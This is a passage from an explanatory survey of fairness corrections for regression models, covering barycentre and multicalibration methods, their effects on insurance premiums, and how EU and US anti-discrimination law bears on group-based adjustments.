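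Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, measured how individual predictions changed on real data. They work for the insurer AXA and worried that customers whose prices jumped would leave. They trained an ordinary model and a fair one, then compared their predictions for each of 1,000 records. On crime rates in US communities, scaled from 0 to 1, the fair model lowered the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from 0.485 to 0.063. The average prediction fell by 0.063, but one community's fell by 0.722 and another's rose by 0.125.

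These figures show that individual changes can be very large even when the average change is small, but they don't measure the effect of optimal transport, because the fair models were trained with the method of Agarwal and colleagues. Many of the comparisons also used different types of model, such as an ordinary random forest and a fair linear model, so some of the changes would have occurred without any fairness constraint. The results on census incomes are even weaker, because in 12 of the 18 experiments the supposedly fair model had a larger gap between the groups than the ordinary one.

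The barycentre correction changes each person's prediction by an amount that depends only on their group and their rank within that group, so an organisation can list every change before it adopts the correction. The correction minimises the mean squared change but doesn't limit the largest one, which depends on how far apart the groups' predictions are at the extremes.

Ruf and Detyniecki propose several repairs for large changes in individual predictions. One caps every increase at a chosen amount, which protects customers from steep price rises but lowers revenue. When the cap is zero, everyone who would have paid more keeps their old prediction, so part of the original gap between the groups can return. Another repair subtracts the largest increase from everyone's prediction. Nobody then pays more, and the reduced gap stays the same, but revenue falls further. A third subtracts the average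 change, which keeps revenue constant. The barycentre doesn't need this repair because it already has overall balance.

### Calibration within groups

The best fair predictor is calibrated for the population but not within groups. People predicted to earn 54,000 euros earn 60,000 on average in group A and 45,000 in group B. If a landlord accepts everyone predicted to earn at least 54,000 euros, applicants who just qualify earn about 15,000 euros more on average in A than in B. The landlord also rejects members of A with expected salaries of 59,000 euros while accepting members of B with expected salaries of 46,000.

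No adjustment can in general remove this conflict. If a predictor $g$ is calibrated within every group, then the average outcome in each group equals the group's average prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s]=\mathbb{E}[g\mid S=s].$$

Under demographic parity, the right-hand side is the same for every group, so the left-hand side must be too. In the running example, the groups average 50 and 40, so no predictor can satisfy both conditions.

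Denuit and colleagues discuss a stricter criterion called sufficiency, which requires that, among people with the same prediction, the whole distribution of outcomes, not only its average, be the same in every group. By the same reasoning, sufficiency and parity can both hold only if the groups' overall outcome distributions are equal.

If two groups have the same average, calibration within groups is compatible with parity, since predicting that average for everyone satisfies both. But requiring both can make predictions very inaccurate. Suppose both groups averaged 45, with standard deviations of 10 in A and 5 in B. Calibrated predictions within a group can't vary more than $f^*$ does there, so under parity the common standard deviation is at most 5. The best predictor that satisfies both conditions keeps B's predictions unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of A's to 5 by randomly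 mixing people with different expected salaries. This adds $0.6\times(100-25)=45$ to the squared error, compared with 6 for parity alone.

Denuit and colleagues give a simple way to calibrate predictions within groups, which they call multibalance correction. It replaces each prediction with the average outcome among people who have that prediction and belong to the same group. In the running example, it turns a $g^*$ prediction of 54 back into 60 for members of A and 45 for members of B. In general, if the groups' $f^*$ distributions have no atoms, it undoes the barycentre correction and returns $f^*$.

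### Motor insurance

In insurance, one group subsidises another when premiums are not calibrated within groups. If the running example's numbers were expected claims, customers who pay 54 would cost the insurer 60 in A and 45 in B. A competitor free to price by group could then attract the members of B with a lower premium and leave the first insurer with the more expensive customers in A.

Charpentier and colleagues applied the barycentre to the French motor data described earlier, in which 64% of the drivers are men. They report its effect on a man and a woman who start with the same predicted chance of a claim.

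| Model | Man, originally 10% | Woman, originally 10% | Man, originally 20% | Woman, originally 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.83% | 10.38% | 19.50% | 20.77% |
| Gradient boosting | 9.66% | 10.49% | 18.68% | 21.63% |
| Random forest | 8.92% | 12.80% | 18.26% | 21.12% |

If every claim costs 1,000 euros, these probabilities translate directly into premiums. A woman whose expected cost is 100 euros would pay 103.80 euros under logistic regression and 128 under the random forest. A man with the same expected cost would pay 98.30 and 89.20 respectively. How much an individual gains or loses therefore depends heavily on the choice of model, even though all three models are meant to predict the same claims.

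The correction raises prices for women, who claim less often. Past discrimination against women is unlikely to explain why they have fewer accidents, so the argument from distorted records gives little support to parity here. A supporter of parity would have to argue that sex is an unacceptable basis for pricing even when it predicts claims accurately.

Denuit and colleagues instead aim for calibration within groups, or multicalibration. They follow Baumann and Loi (2023), who argue that insurance is fair if the same price buys the same expected benefit, whatever the customer's group. Under parity, members of different groups are equally likely to face any given price, but that price can buy them different expected benefits.

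Besides the direct correction described above, they propose an iterative one that copes better with small groups:

1. Sort customers into ten bins by premium, and within each bin compute the average difference between claims and premiums for each group.
2. Pull each group's figure towards the average for the whole bin, more strongly when the group has little data.
3. Move each premium a fifth of the way towards removing the remaining difference, and repeat from the start until the changes are below 1%.

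Denuit and colleagues tested multicalibration on 677,991 French motor policies. The ordinary model had a deviance (a measure of prediction error for claim counts) of 36,311 on the test data. Calibrating it for the whole portfolio lowered this to 33,883, and calibrating it within groups lowered it to 33,780. They point out that multicalibration improves accuracy whereas fairness requirements usually reduce it, but about 96% of the improvement came from calibrating for the whole portfolio, which does nothing for fairness between groups. The groups were three ranges of vehicle age, so the experiment shows that the algorithm works but not how it would affect men and women or people of different races.

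Multicalibration can't replace parity for someone who objects to the group difference itself, because $f^*$ is already multicalibrated when the model may use the group. Multicalibration also generally requires different premiums for different groups. Denuit and colleagues prove that if an insurer may not use the attribute, correcting a premium to make it multicalibrated gives a permitted premium only when customers who pay the same already have the same average claims in every group. They therefore limit their proposal to features that insurers may legally use, such as health or disability status in some settings.

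### Sex and insurance premiums in EU law

In the EU, *Article 5 Actuarial factors* of Directive 2004/113/EC requires that the use of sex as a factor in new insurance contracts not lead to differences in individuals' premiums and benefits. It originally let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union declared that exception invalid from 21 December 2012 in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011).

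The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that insurers may still collect data on sex and use them for reserves, internal pricing and monitoring, provided that individuals' premiums do not differ as a result. Insurers may also use features correlated with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". For example, they may use engine size in motor insurance even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not a driver's height or weight. The rule doesn't cover occupational pensions, which fall under a separate directive.

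Unlike demographic parity, this rule allows men to pay higher premiums on average if they drive more powerful cars. The barycentre correction uses sex to calculate each premium, and two drivers who differ only in sex pay the same only if they hold the same rank in their groups. Zehlike and colleagues suggest that insurers could use a full correction to comply with the Court's ruling. The wording of Article 5 weighs against this, because the correction's use of sex would make individuals' premiums differ. Neither Article 5 nor the guidelines mention corrections of this kind, so the question remains open.

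An unaware fair predictor does not use sex directly, but the most accurate one infers it from other features. This inference would be hard to reconcile with the guidelines if a feature affected the premium only because it helped to identify women. Measuring the gap between the sexes is much safer legally, since the guidelines expressly allow insurers to use data on sex to monitor their portfolios.

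According to Zehlike and colleagues, EU law outside insurance can permit a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without mentioning that group, if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. A larger disadvantage is harder to justify, so an organisation has a reason to reduce a gap even if it doesn't close it. However, they also report that once candidates have their scores, the Court of Justice does not allow an automatic and unconditional preference based on a protected attribute. They therefore recommend that a person review the corrected ranking and have the power to overrule it.

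### Group-based corrections in US law

US employment law limits the aware correction more directly. The U.S. Code (2011) makes it unlawful, when selecting people for jobs or promotion, to adjust scores on employment-related tests or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that applied Feldman and colleagues' repair of men's and women's scores to a hiring test would be adjusting scores by sex. The wording leaves unclear whether a machine-learning model's output counts as a test result.

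In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city had unlawfully treated candidates by race when it threw out test results because the higher scorers were white, unless it had a valid defence. For that defence, an employer needs strong evidence that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act, and fear of a claim is not enough. Under this standard, a difference between two groups' predictions would probably not by itself justify a race-based correction.

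Zehlike and colleagues read the case law as giving an organisation more freedom while it is still designing a test. It could correct the scores in its training data and then train a model that doesn't use the protected attribute. The model would apply the same formula to every applicant, but parity would no longer be guaranteed.

Since an executive order of April 2025, federal agencies have moved away from disparate-impact rules, which had given organisations a legal reason to reduce differences between groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from its lending rules with effect from 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center opposes the change. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, it traces the test to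 a 1977 rule and argues that 50 years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators support it.

In June 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports the department's objection that the guidelines create liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

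For US organisations, these changes weaken the legal case for demographic parity but do not make it safer to achieve parity by treating groups differently. An employer that adopted the aware correction to avoid a disparate-impact claim would now face less pressure from federal agencies to close the gap, while the ban on adjusting test scores by group would still apply.
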